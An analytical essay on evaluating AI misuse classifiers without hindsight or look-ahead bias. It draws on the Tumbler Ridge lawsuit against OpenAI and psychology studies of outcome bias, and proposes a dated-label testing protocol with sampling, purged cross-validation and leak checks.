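Survivors, victims' relatives and the government of British Columbia are suing OpenAI. In a complaint amended on 8 December 2026, the plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's Intelligence and Investigations Team recommended telling the RCMP about the first account and that the company rejected the recommendation twice. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports an earlier version of the claim, in which the company's global affairs team overruled the recommendations. The plaintiffs say the company wanted to protect its reputation and valuation.

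In a motion of 6 December, described in EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen's Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026), OpenAI denies acting to protect its valuation, its public image or a stock-market listing, and says Altman took no part in the decision. It also says that ChatGPT declined more than 1,800 of the user's prompts and urged her over 500 times to seek professional help, and that more than 10,000 messages contain no reference to the school or to any plaintiff. The court hasn't ruled on liability, and a hearing on the motion to dismiss is set for 11 February 2027.

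Some evidence of disagreement inside the company comes from outside the complaint. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in February that about a dozen employees reviewed the account and that some wanted to alert the police, according to Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a critical commentary by a law firm. The claim that some staff favoured a referral is therefore better supported than the alleged motive for refusing one.

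Many of the conversations that have since become public came from the second account, including one on the day of the attack. None of those messages existed in June 2025, so using them to judge the June decision would be look-ahead bias. Even if a reader excludes them, knowing about the shooting can still influence their judgment.

### One outcome, three verdicts

The flag, the reviewers' judgement and the referral rule answered different questions, so they need separate scores.

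The flag meant that a person should look at the account. It was correct and came more than seven months before the attack, so it counts as a success under both whole-case and in-time scoring. The second account needs its own entry because the system for catching returning users failed on it, and the violence classifier may have failed too, depending on the answer to Follman's question. Someone who scores people instead of accounts would record a single success and leave out both the failure and the possible failure on the second account.

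The reviewers had to judge whether the user was planning an attack, and how soon. The shooting proves that she was dangerous, but not that an attack was imminent in June, since it came more than seven months later. If the label means "will attack within a month", the outcome supports the reviewers who saw no imminent attack, but if it means "will ever attack", the outcome contradicts anyone who judged the account safe. An evaluator has to choose the period the label covers before looking at the outcome, because otherwise they could defend almost any verdict by choosing a period that fits it.

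It also matters whose judgement is being scored. If the investigations team did recommend a referral, its members recognised the danger, and the error lies with whoever overruled them. If the reviewers found no credible plan, any error was theirs. The company's final action was the same in both versions, so a database that records only "banned, not referred" doesn't show which version is true.

The referral rule set how much danger justifies a call to the police. According to Edelson, OpenAI's policy required "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". The rule failed in this case, in the sense that an account whose owner went on to kill eight people fell outside it. But a rule has to be judged over all the accounts it covers, and every rule short of reporting everyone will miss somebody. In an invented example, a provider flags 10,000 accounts a year for violent content,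 and 5 of their owners later attack someone:

| Rule | Accounts referred | Future attackers referred | Others referred | Recall | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 50 | 1 | 49 | 20% | 0.5% | 2% |
| Loose | 1,000 | 4 | 996 | 80% | 10% | 0.4% |
| Refer everyone | 10,000 | 5 | 9,995 | 100% | 100% | 0.05% |

The loose rule refers 3 more future attackers to the police than the strict rule does, along with 947 more people who would never have attacked anyone. Whether that is worth it depends on how often a referral prevents an attack and on what a police visit does to a distressed teenager who was only writing fiction. The shooting is not evidence about either. O'Leary similarly writes that referrals have to balance public safety against the privacy of users, most of whom do nothing wrong.

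OpenAI has since loosened its rule. The new criteria allow for a user who poses a risk of imminent violence but never mentions a target, a weapon or a date, and O'Leary says the company would refer the banned account if it discovered the account today. This is an admission about the old rule, which excluded a case the company now wants to refer. It doesn't show that the reviewers misapplied that rule, though critics may read it as an admission that the June decision was wrong. O'Leary dates the work on the new criteria to several months before her letter, so it probably began before the shooting. But she made the statement about this account after the shooting, when the company already knew the outcome.

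### Why the same text reads differently afterwards

In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured how knowing an outcome affects people's judgment of how likely it was. In one experiment, students read a short passage about the 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. All of them then estimated, in light of the passage, how likely each of four outcomes had been: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement, and a stalemate without one. One group read only the passage. For the other four groups, the passage ended with an extra sentence that presented one of the outcomes as what had happened, a different one for each group.

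Students who didn't know the outcome gave a British victory an average probability of 33.8%, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57.2%. False reports had this effect too. The Gurkhas didn't win, but students who believed they had gave a Gurkha victory 38.4%, compared with 21.3% among those who didn't know the outcome. Each of the four possible outcomes gained between 15 and 23 points among students who believed it had happened. The tendency to see an outcome as more predictable after learning of it is called *hindsight bias*.

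The students also rated how relevant each fact in the passage was, and those ratings changed with the reported outcome. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked students who knew the outcome to answer as they would have without knowing it, but they still overestimated how likely they would have thought that outcome was. Telling people who relabel old conversations to ignore the outcome is therefore not enough to remove the bias.

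Suppose that in one week of June a user complains to a chatbot about being lonely and asks it for a story about a pupil who brings a gun to school. A reviewer that month may see a lonely teenager and a dark story. If the user later attacks a school, a reviewer who knows this will probably read the same messages as a motive and a rehearsal, and may write "clear warning signs" in the database. That late label would then count against the classifier or the person who passed the account in June.

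We need to distinguish late labels that record what happened later from those that judge what the evidence showed at the time. The evaluator is right to use the fact that the user later killed people for marking, even though nobody could have known it in June. But knowing the outcome makes a judgement about whether the conversations showed in June that the user would kill people less reliable. The investigators who relabelled the server script in the opening example had found new evidence about what the user did with it, whereas a reviewer who rereads an attacker's old messages may have no new evidence about the messages.

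Fischhoff in effect ran Fonseca's test for look-ahead on people, and they failed it.

### When a sound decision turns out badly

Hindsight bias affects judgments of how likely an event seemed, while a related error, outcome bias, affects judgments of how good a decision was and can appear even when everybody agrees on the odds. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey demonstrated it in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988). In one of their cases, a 55-year-old man has chest pain that has forced him to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and add about five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients die from it. The physician decides to operate. In one version the operation succeeds, and in the other the patient dies.

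Students rated the decision on a scale from 3 (clearly correct, the opposite would be inexcusable) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). The average was 0.85 when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died. The risk was 8% in both versions, and the students knew everything relevant that the physician knew, so they could not learn from the result whether it had been right to operate. Students tended to say no when Baron and Hershey asked whether outcomes ought to count in such ratings, but they still gave higher ratings when the outcome was good.

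The effect also appears in experts. In *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care* (1991), Caplan, Posner and Cheney gave 112 anaesthesiologists descriptions of 21 cases in which a patient was harmed. Each case had two versions, identical except that the injury was temporary in one and permanent in the other. The share of anaesthesiologists who rated the care as appropriate was 31 percentage points lower when the injury was permanent.

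*Determinations of Negligence and the Hindsight Bias* (LaBine and LaBine, 1996) probably offers the closest parallel to the OpenAI decision. In the study, members of the public read the same account of a therapist treating a potentially dangerous patient, but with different endings or none. Those who read that the patient became violent found the violence more foreseeable and the therapist's actions less reasonable than the other readers did, and were more likely to call the therapist negligent.

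None of these experiments used chatbot conversations, so the effect sizes don't carry over, but the direction probably does. The bias works against OpenAI in this case. It favours providers in the far more common case where a reviewer carelessly passes an alarming account and the decision looks fine because nothing happens.

Outcome bias could also affect a company's next rule. After a shooting, the missed referral is easy to picture, while the people a looser rule would needlessly report to the police are known only as a statistic. OpenAI's looser rule may be better than the old one, but the shooting alone can't establish that.

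### The accounts that nobody reopens

Journalists, lawyers and ministers examined this account because its owner killed people. Nobody has published a similar examination of the other accounts that OpenAI flagged for violent content in June 2025 and didn't refer to the police. Another case went to court because it, too, ended in killings. A woman is suing OpenAI over the shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged it. The company replies that it could not have known what the attacker planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

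An evaluator who collected such cases would see only the column of future attackers in the invented table. Of those 5 people, the strict rule referred 1, the loose rule referred 4, and referring everyone caught all 5. The evaluator could not calculate precision or the false positive rate, because both require the number of harmless people referred, and the collection includes none of them. Reporting everyone would therefore always look like the best rule.

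Cases chosen by outcome are less useful for estimating recall than they seem. The evaluator would need to know about every attack by a user of the service, including attacks that nobody connected to an account. Successful referrals can also look like false alarms. If a police visit prevents an attack, the record shows only a referral with no violence after it.

Warning signs have the same problem. Lawyers can find violent fantasies in an attacker's messages and present them as the signal that reviewers missed. The strength of that signal depends on how many harmless users write similar things. If half of all flagged accounts contained such fantasies, finding them would barely help a reviewer pick out the dangerous accounts, even if every attacker had written them.

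Both sides in the lawsuit also select from the account's messages. The plaintiffs quote the messages that fit what happened later. OpenAI counts the messages that mention neither the school nor the plaintiffs, but a user can be dangerous without naming a target, as the company recognises in its new criteria. Its figure of 1,800 declined prompts shows that the model often refused, but it may also show that the user often asked for things she shouldn't have had. The number of refusals before the ban would be more useful than the total for judging the June decision.

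### Why the outcome still has to count

It would also be a mistake for evaluators to ignore what happened later and judge a decision only by the information available at the time. If the June verdict stayed the final label, the company's database would list the account as "no credible and imminent planning", and every test marked against that label would record a correct decision. The danger is clearest with the second account, which OpenAI found only because of the shooting. Without the shooting, the failure to recognise a banned user would still count as a success, or wouldn't be in the statistics at all.

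Baron and Hershey's experiment also depends on the students knowing everything the physician knew, a condition that rarely holds outside a laboratory. Outsiders don't know what OpenAI's reviewers saw in June 2025, so the bad outcome is legitimate, though weak, evidence that the reviewers overlooked something. A company that wants to be judged by what it knew at the time has to let somebody see that information. British Columbia's attorney general said in September that OpenAI had refused to give the province the chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*).

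The outcome justifies opening a file and correcting the label for what the user did, but it is a poor guide to what the reviewers should have seen in that file.

A fair review of the June decision would need the first account as it stood that day, with no later messages. It would also need the referral rule then in force and the dated recommendations of each person involved, so that reviewers who saw the danger are scored separately from managers who overruled them. *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reports that in early December a judge ordered that most of the conversations could be made public. That order helps reconstruct the account, but not the internal recommendations.

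The review would need other accounts for comparison. Suppose OpenAI randomly drew 300 accounts from those it flagged for violence in the same months and added the attacker's account. New reviewers who don't know which user became violent would then apply both the old rule and the new one to every account. If they referred 60 of the 300 under the new rule, the estimated referral rate for flagged accounts would be 20%, give or take about 5 percentage points. This would also be close to the false positive rate among flagged accounts, since almost none of those users will have attacked anyone. If the reviewers referred the attacker's account and few others, the danger was visible in June. If they did not refer it, or referred it along with a third of the sample, knowing about the shooting has made the June decision look worse than it was.

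Recall would remain uncertain whatever the company did, because attacks are rare. Even if reviewers referred 4 of 5 known attackers, the true referral rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to nearly 100%. Counting the dangerous users whom the classifier never flagged would again require randomly reviewing unflagged accounts, most of which belong to people who have given the company no reason to read their conversations.

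## A test protocol that keeps later knowledge out

A company can prevent most of these errors by keeping a dated record of its labels and deciding before a test which ones it may use at each stage. The protocol below is for a classifier running on live traffic.

### The eight steps

1. Store every label with its date, its source and the usage policy then in force. Add each correction as a new entry and never overwrite the old one. Otherwise nobody can reconstruct what the company knew at an earlier date.
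2. Save the classifier's score for each conversation at the moment of decision, together with the inputs, the threshold and the version of the classifier. If the company recomputes scores later, the inputs may include fields that somebody filled in after the decision, such as "suspended". A retrained version would also have an unfair advantage. *When Does Oversampling Help?* notes that a classifier that re-evaluates a case while waiting for its label may have learned from other labels in the meantime.
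3. Train the classifier only with labels on record on the day of the build. This keeps out the kind of hindsight that added 19 points to the detection rate of Miller and colleagues' malware detector.
4. Set the threshold on cases from outside both the training set and the test, again with labels on record that day. A threshold chosen on the test cases will suit them better than it suits new traffic.
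5. Draw a random sample of unflagged conversations as the traffic arrives, and have reviewers label it. Otherwise the classifier's misses stay in the database as harmless.
6. Have some reviewers work without knowing the outcome or the classifier's score. This guards against outcome bias and against deference to the classifier. Flagged and unflagged conversations should be in the same queue, or reviewers can guess the score. Other reviewers need all the later evidence to establish what the user did, so the database needs a separate field for each group's labels.
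7. Mark the saved scores after a waiting period fixed in advance, and again as labels change. Fixing the date stops the company from choosing the moment when the score looks best, and the repeat markings show whether the score has settled.
8. Report S(t,t), S(t,T) and S(T,T) together, where the first letter gives the date of the labels used for building and the second the date of those used for marking. S(t,T) is the best measure of what the classifier achieved. Reporting all three keeps a company from publishing only the most flattering one, and shows whether two large effects have cancelled out.

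### A calendar example

Suppose a company builds a classifier at the start of 1 June, tests it on that month's conversations, and scores it on 1 September. Reviewers give each conversation in the data a first label on the day it takes place. An investigation normally starts the same day and reaches a verdict 30 days later, but some start only after a victim complains.

| Task | Date | Conversations | Labels allowed |
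|---|---|---|---|
| Train | 1 June | January to March, and possibly May | On record by 31 May |
| Set the threshold | 1 June | April | On record by 31 May |
| Save the scores | 1 to 30 June | June | None |
| Mark for S(t,t) | 1 to 30 June | June | First labels |
| Mark for S(t,T) | 1 September | June | On record 60 days after each conversation |
| Rebuild for S(T,T) | 1 September | January to May | On record by 31 August |
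| Mark again | 1 December | June | On record by 30 November |

The company marks the rebuilt classifier on the June conversations too, against the same 60-day labels.

Those labels allow the same amount of time for misuse in each conversation to come to light. On 1 September, a conversation from 1 June is 92 days old, while one from 30 June is only 63 days old. If the company used every label on record that day, misuse from early June would have had a month longer to come to light, and early June would look more harmful than late June. The last 60-day label is due on 29 August, so all of them are ready by 1 September. An investigation can start up to 30 days late and still count. The December marking reflects slower investigations and successful appeals.

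The May conversations are harder to handle. An investigation that starts on 1 May ends on 31 May, just in time for the build, but any that start later are still open. The company must not train on verdicts that arrive in June. For the open cases, it could train on the first labels, leave the cases out, or treat them as unlabelled. None of these options involves look-ahead, and a backtest should use whichever one the company would have chosen.

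Yin, Amoaba and colleagues (2026), in *Drift or Immaturity?*, compared such options on 4.2 million American mortgages. A mortgage can take years to default, so a recent loan in good standing is an open case. They trained classifiers on what lenders could have known at various dates and used them to predict the default rates of recent loans:

| Training labels | Error, 2006–12 | Error, 2013–18 | AUC, 2006–12 | AUC, 2013–18 |
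|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open cases count as "no default" | 66% | 59% | 0.810 | 0.739 |
| Settled cases only | 78% | 116% | 0.735 | 0.777 |
| Open cases treated as unlabelled | 49% | 26% | 0.823 | 0.786 |

The error is the median gap between the predicted and true default rates, relative to the true rate. Leaving out the open cases made the predicted rates less accurate in both periods, because the older loans came from a different housing market. Leaving them out had a mixed effect on AUC. The third method treats each loan without a default as unlabelled and allows for the probability that a default would already have shown up. It did better than the other two methods throughout.

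Unlike a default, a harm label can be reversed if an investigation clears the user. But in the malware data, early verdicts of "malicious" were much more reliable than early verdicts of "harmless". A reasonable compromise for May might therefore be to train on first labels of "harmful" and treat the open "harmless" cases as unlabelled.

If the June classifier left out the May cases, part of the rebuilt version's advantage comes simply from having newer examples. That part is still look-ahead inflation, because nobody had the May verdicts on 1 June.

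### Estimating what the classifier missed

Suppose the company handles a million conversations in June. The classifier flags 5,000, and investigators find that 3,000 of these are harmful. If nobody reviews the other 995,000, recall appears to be 100%.

The company therefore investigates a random 10,000 of the 995,000 unflagged conversations and finds 20 harmful ones. Each conversation in the sample represents 99.5 unflagged ones, so the classifier missed about 1,990 harmful conversations, and its recall is 3,000 / 4,990, or 60%. A sample of this size could by chance have contained from about 12 to 31 harmful conversations, which puts recall between roughly 49% and 71%. If the company had sampled 1,000 conversations and found 2 harmful ones, the range for recall would be about 29% to 93%.

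A victim's complaint may reveal another missed case outside the sample. The company should correct that label but leave the case out of the estimate, because the sample already represents it.

The sample needs the same waiting period and depth of investigation as the flagged cases. Prati and de Faria also recommend reporting how much of a measure's denominator comes from verified cases, and giving no figure for a class that has no verified cases. A company that found no harmful cases of some rare kind in June should report that it can't calculate recall for that kind, not that recall was 0% or 100%.

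### How long to wait

The waiting period before training a classifier need not be the same length as the one before scoring it. A longer wait before scoring only delays the result, but a longer wait before training also leaves the newest examples out of the training data.

The company can use old cases to decide how long to wait before marking. For conversations from a year ago, it can calculate what share of the harmful labels now on record had arrived within 30, 60 and 90 days. Yin and colleagues call this share the *maturity* of the labels. If labels are normally 90% mature after 60 days, and investigators have found 90 harmful conversations by then, the estimated total is 90 / 0.9 = 100.

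In a preregistered test, Yin and colleagues corrected the training labels for maturity, which cut the error of predicted rates by 73% for small-business loans and by 91% for federal court cases. The baseline classifiers counted open cases as negative, which is a low bar. Yin and colleagues advise reporting maturity next to every score that depends on labels. Without it, recent harm always looks rarer than older harm, and a monitor may wrongly report this as drift. They also proved that some standard methods for choosing how much past data to use then select the newest and least complete data, and that more data makes this failure more certain.

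The correction assumes that labels arrive as fast as they used to. In one of Yin and colleagues' examples, a group's outcomes arrive 30% faster than usual, and the standard correction overestimates its final rate by 19%. An AI company could make the same mistake if it hires more investigators and its labels start arriving faster. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) gives a similar warning about payment fraud, and adds that the earliest labels may not be typical of the rest.

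Adjusting for label maturity corrects the number of harmful cases but not necessarily recall, because the slowest cases to confirm may be the ones the classifier missed. In a simulation by Prati and de Faria, positive cases took 60 steps to confirm and negative cases took 5. Recall was 0.859 on confirmed cases and 0.711 on all cases. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) proves that certain statistical guarantees hold despite delays in human audits, assuming that an audit's length doesn't depend on its result. Misuse investigations probably violate that assumption, because confirming a disguised attack takes longer than dismissing an innocent question. The company should therefore wait until nearly all investigations have closed and report how many are still open.

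For training, Gaikwad (2026), in *Delay Complexity Dimension*, shows that a moderate wait can be better than none. Suppose that a developer has a total time T to collect n cases and waits a time W for each label. Only n(1 − W/T) cases are then usable, but the chance that a label is wrong falls from ν₀ to ν₀e^(−βW), where β is the speed at which errors disappear. The classifier's extra error, compared with the best classifier of its type, is at most

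C₁ν₀²e^(−2βW) + C₂d / [n(1 − W/T)],

where d measures how complex the classifier is, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. A longer wait shrinks the first term and increases the second. In a simulation built on these assumptions, the extra error fell from 0.068 with no wait to almost zero at a wait of 6 time units, then rose again.

Longer waits only helped, up to the maximum of 30 days, on real advertising data with about 16 million clicks. Those data contain every label, so waiting didn't reduce the number of cases. Gaikwad's formula also leaves out drift, so it understates the harm from waiting when attackers keep changing their methods.

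A developer can avoid part of the wait by training on temporary labels. *Mind the Gap* (Sarig, Guy and colleagues, KDD, 2025) describes this approach for systems at Meta that predict which customers won't pay. The true labels take weeks or months to arrive, and customers' behaviour can change a lot in that time. The researchers built temporary labels from what happened soon after each transaction. These contain more errors than the final labels but reflect more recent behaviour. In live use, the method raised revenue by a statistically significant amount, even after accounting for unpaid bills. A safety team could similarly treat a complaint in the first week as a temporary label for training, but it would still need the final verdicts to evaluate the classifier.

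### Purged cross-validation

Ordinary cross-validation can leak information when each label depends on a period of time, because the same events may determine the labels of both a training case and a test case. The finance researcher Marcos López de Prado developed *purged cross-validation* in 2017 to prevent this.

Suppose a company has 300 days of conversations, with labels that each take 30 days to form, and divides them into five blocks of 60 days. When it tests on days 121 to 180, the test labels form between day 121 and day 210. *Purging* removes every training case whose 30-day labeling period overlaps with that span, so the company drops days 91 to 120 and days 181 to 210. An *embargo* of 5%, or 15 days, then removes days 211 to 225, because the test events may influence later cases even without overlap. The company trains on days 1 to 90 and days 226 to 300.

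That training set still contains 75 days from after the test. A classifier for day 121 could not have learned from attacks on day 250, so purged cross-validation doesn't measure what a company could have achieved at the time. A simple time-ordered test measures this better. If the test also limits training labels to those on record when the classifier was built, it needs no separate purge. In the calendar example, this rule already excludes all the verdicts on conversations after 1 May.

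Purged cross-validation is more useful for choosing between designs before the build. A time-ordered test covers only one stretch of history, so its result may depend on which attacks occurred then. Cross-validation tests each design on every block. A variant called *combinatorial purged cross-validation* holds out several blocks at once. With six blocks, holding out two at a time gives 15 splits, which combine into five complete test histories. The company could do this with data from before June and keep June for the final test. It should also keep all conversations from one account or one jailbreak template on the same side of each split, since purging by date can leave them on both sides.

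### Checking the code for leaks

A company with correctly dated labels can still make a mistake in the code that selects them. To check for one, it can apply Fonseca's test by reversing every label recorded after 31 May, rebuilding the June classifier with the same random settings and comparing the scores. Even if no score changes, there may be a leak that this alteration failed to reveal.

In July 2026, Fonseca proved that no method can settle the question for every possible pipeline (the chain of steps that turns data into decisions). The difficulty arises when the time a piece of data becomes available depends on its values, as when a rule releases a "harmful" label at once but holds a "harmless" one for 30 days.

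The proof relies on the halting problem, which is that no general procedure can determine, for every computer program, whether the program will ever stop. For any program, Fonseca constructs a pipeline that runs it one step at a time and treats a future figure as available only once the program has stopped. The pipeline looks ahead if and only if the program stops, so a method that could always tell whether a pipeline looks ahead would also solve the halting problem. A systematic search will eventually find a leak if there is one, but in general no search can establish that there is none.

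The problem becomes solvable when availability times don't depend on data values, as with a fixed publication schedule or the recorded dates in a label log. Fonseca built a checker for such pipelines that reads their code without running it. For each intermediate result, the checker works out the latest availability time of anything that contributed to it. It rejects a decision dated t if that time is later than t. If code averages labels up to 1 September and stamps the average "1 June", the checker still treats the average as information from September.

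The time this takes grows in proportion to the pipeline's length, as long as the availability rules stay simple. Fonseca confirmed this for pipelines of 10 to 100,000 steps.

Fonseca then compared the checker with two other methods on 53 small pipelines, 33 of which contained a planted leak. The checker caught all 33. A two-run comparison like the one above missed 18. In some of these cases, the leak affected a date that the comparison didn't sample. In others, the altered value stayed on the same side of a threshold, so the decision didn't change. A method that compares results across shifted time windows missed all 33.

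The checker also rejected 15 of the 20 clean pipelines, while the other two methods rejected none. It doesn't examine the arithmetic, so it rejects a pipeline that subtracts a future number from itself, even though the result is always zero. Fonseca designed the pipelines to be difficult, so the misses and false alarms don't show how often such errors occur in ordinary code. In a smaller test on real market data, the checker accepted all four clean pipelines and rejected all five leaky ones. A two-run comparison exposed four of those five.

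The checker works only on pipelines written in Fonseca's small formal language, so a safety team can't run it directly on its existing code. It also doesn't verify the dates it receives, so it may approve a pipeline that looks ahead if a date in the label log is wrong. The two-run comparison is therefore easier to start with, but the checker is worth the extra work for the code that selects labels by date.

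### Costs and limits

A company may not be able to keep every conversation until the marking date. European data-protection law limits how long companies may store personal data, and users can delete conversations themselves. These deletions shrink the test and can also bias it. If a company keeps flagged conversations longer than unflagged ones, some of the misses will be gone by September while the successes remain, and recall will look too high. Reviewers could label the random sample before the deletion date, and the company might then keep only scores, labels and dates. But investigators couldn't reread a deleted conversation when new evidence came in.

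Reviews also take a lot of time. At five minutes each, a sample of 10,000 conversations takes about 830 hours, roughly five months of full-time work for one person, and a proper investigation takes far longer. The same reviewers could be improving the classifier instead. In Miller and colleagues' malware study, an average of 10 well-chosen reviews a day raised detection by 5 points. Their method of choosing files improved detection by 17 points more than the usual practice of reviewing the files that the detector is least sure about. But reviews chosen this way are poor evidence about recall because they concentrate on suspicious files. A company needs both sampled and targeted reviews, and has to keep the two apart in its records.

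The results also come late, and by 1 September the company may have replaced the classifier it built on 1 June. *Proactive Detection of Model Degradation in Financial Fraud Prediction with Delayed Labels* describes a "blind period" of one to six months in which a fraud model can get worse without anyone noticing. The first labels can give an earlier warning, but only of failures that a reviewer can recognise on the day.

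A classifier that blocks requests may prevent the harm that would have proved it right, so a correct block can look like a false alarm. One way to avoid this is to run the new classifier alongside the one in service, saving its scores without acting on them. The existing classifier will still block some requests, and reviewers have to judge those by their content.

No check of the pipeline, including Fonseca's, can show what a base model learned in pretraining. Scores saved in June avoid this problem because the model that produced them already existed. But if a company runs June's conversations through a base model released in October, that model may have learned about later events in pretraining, even if every label in the pipeline has the right date.
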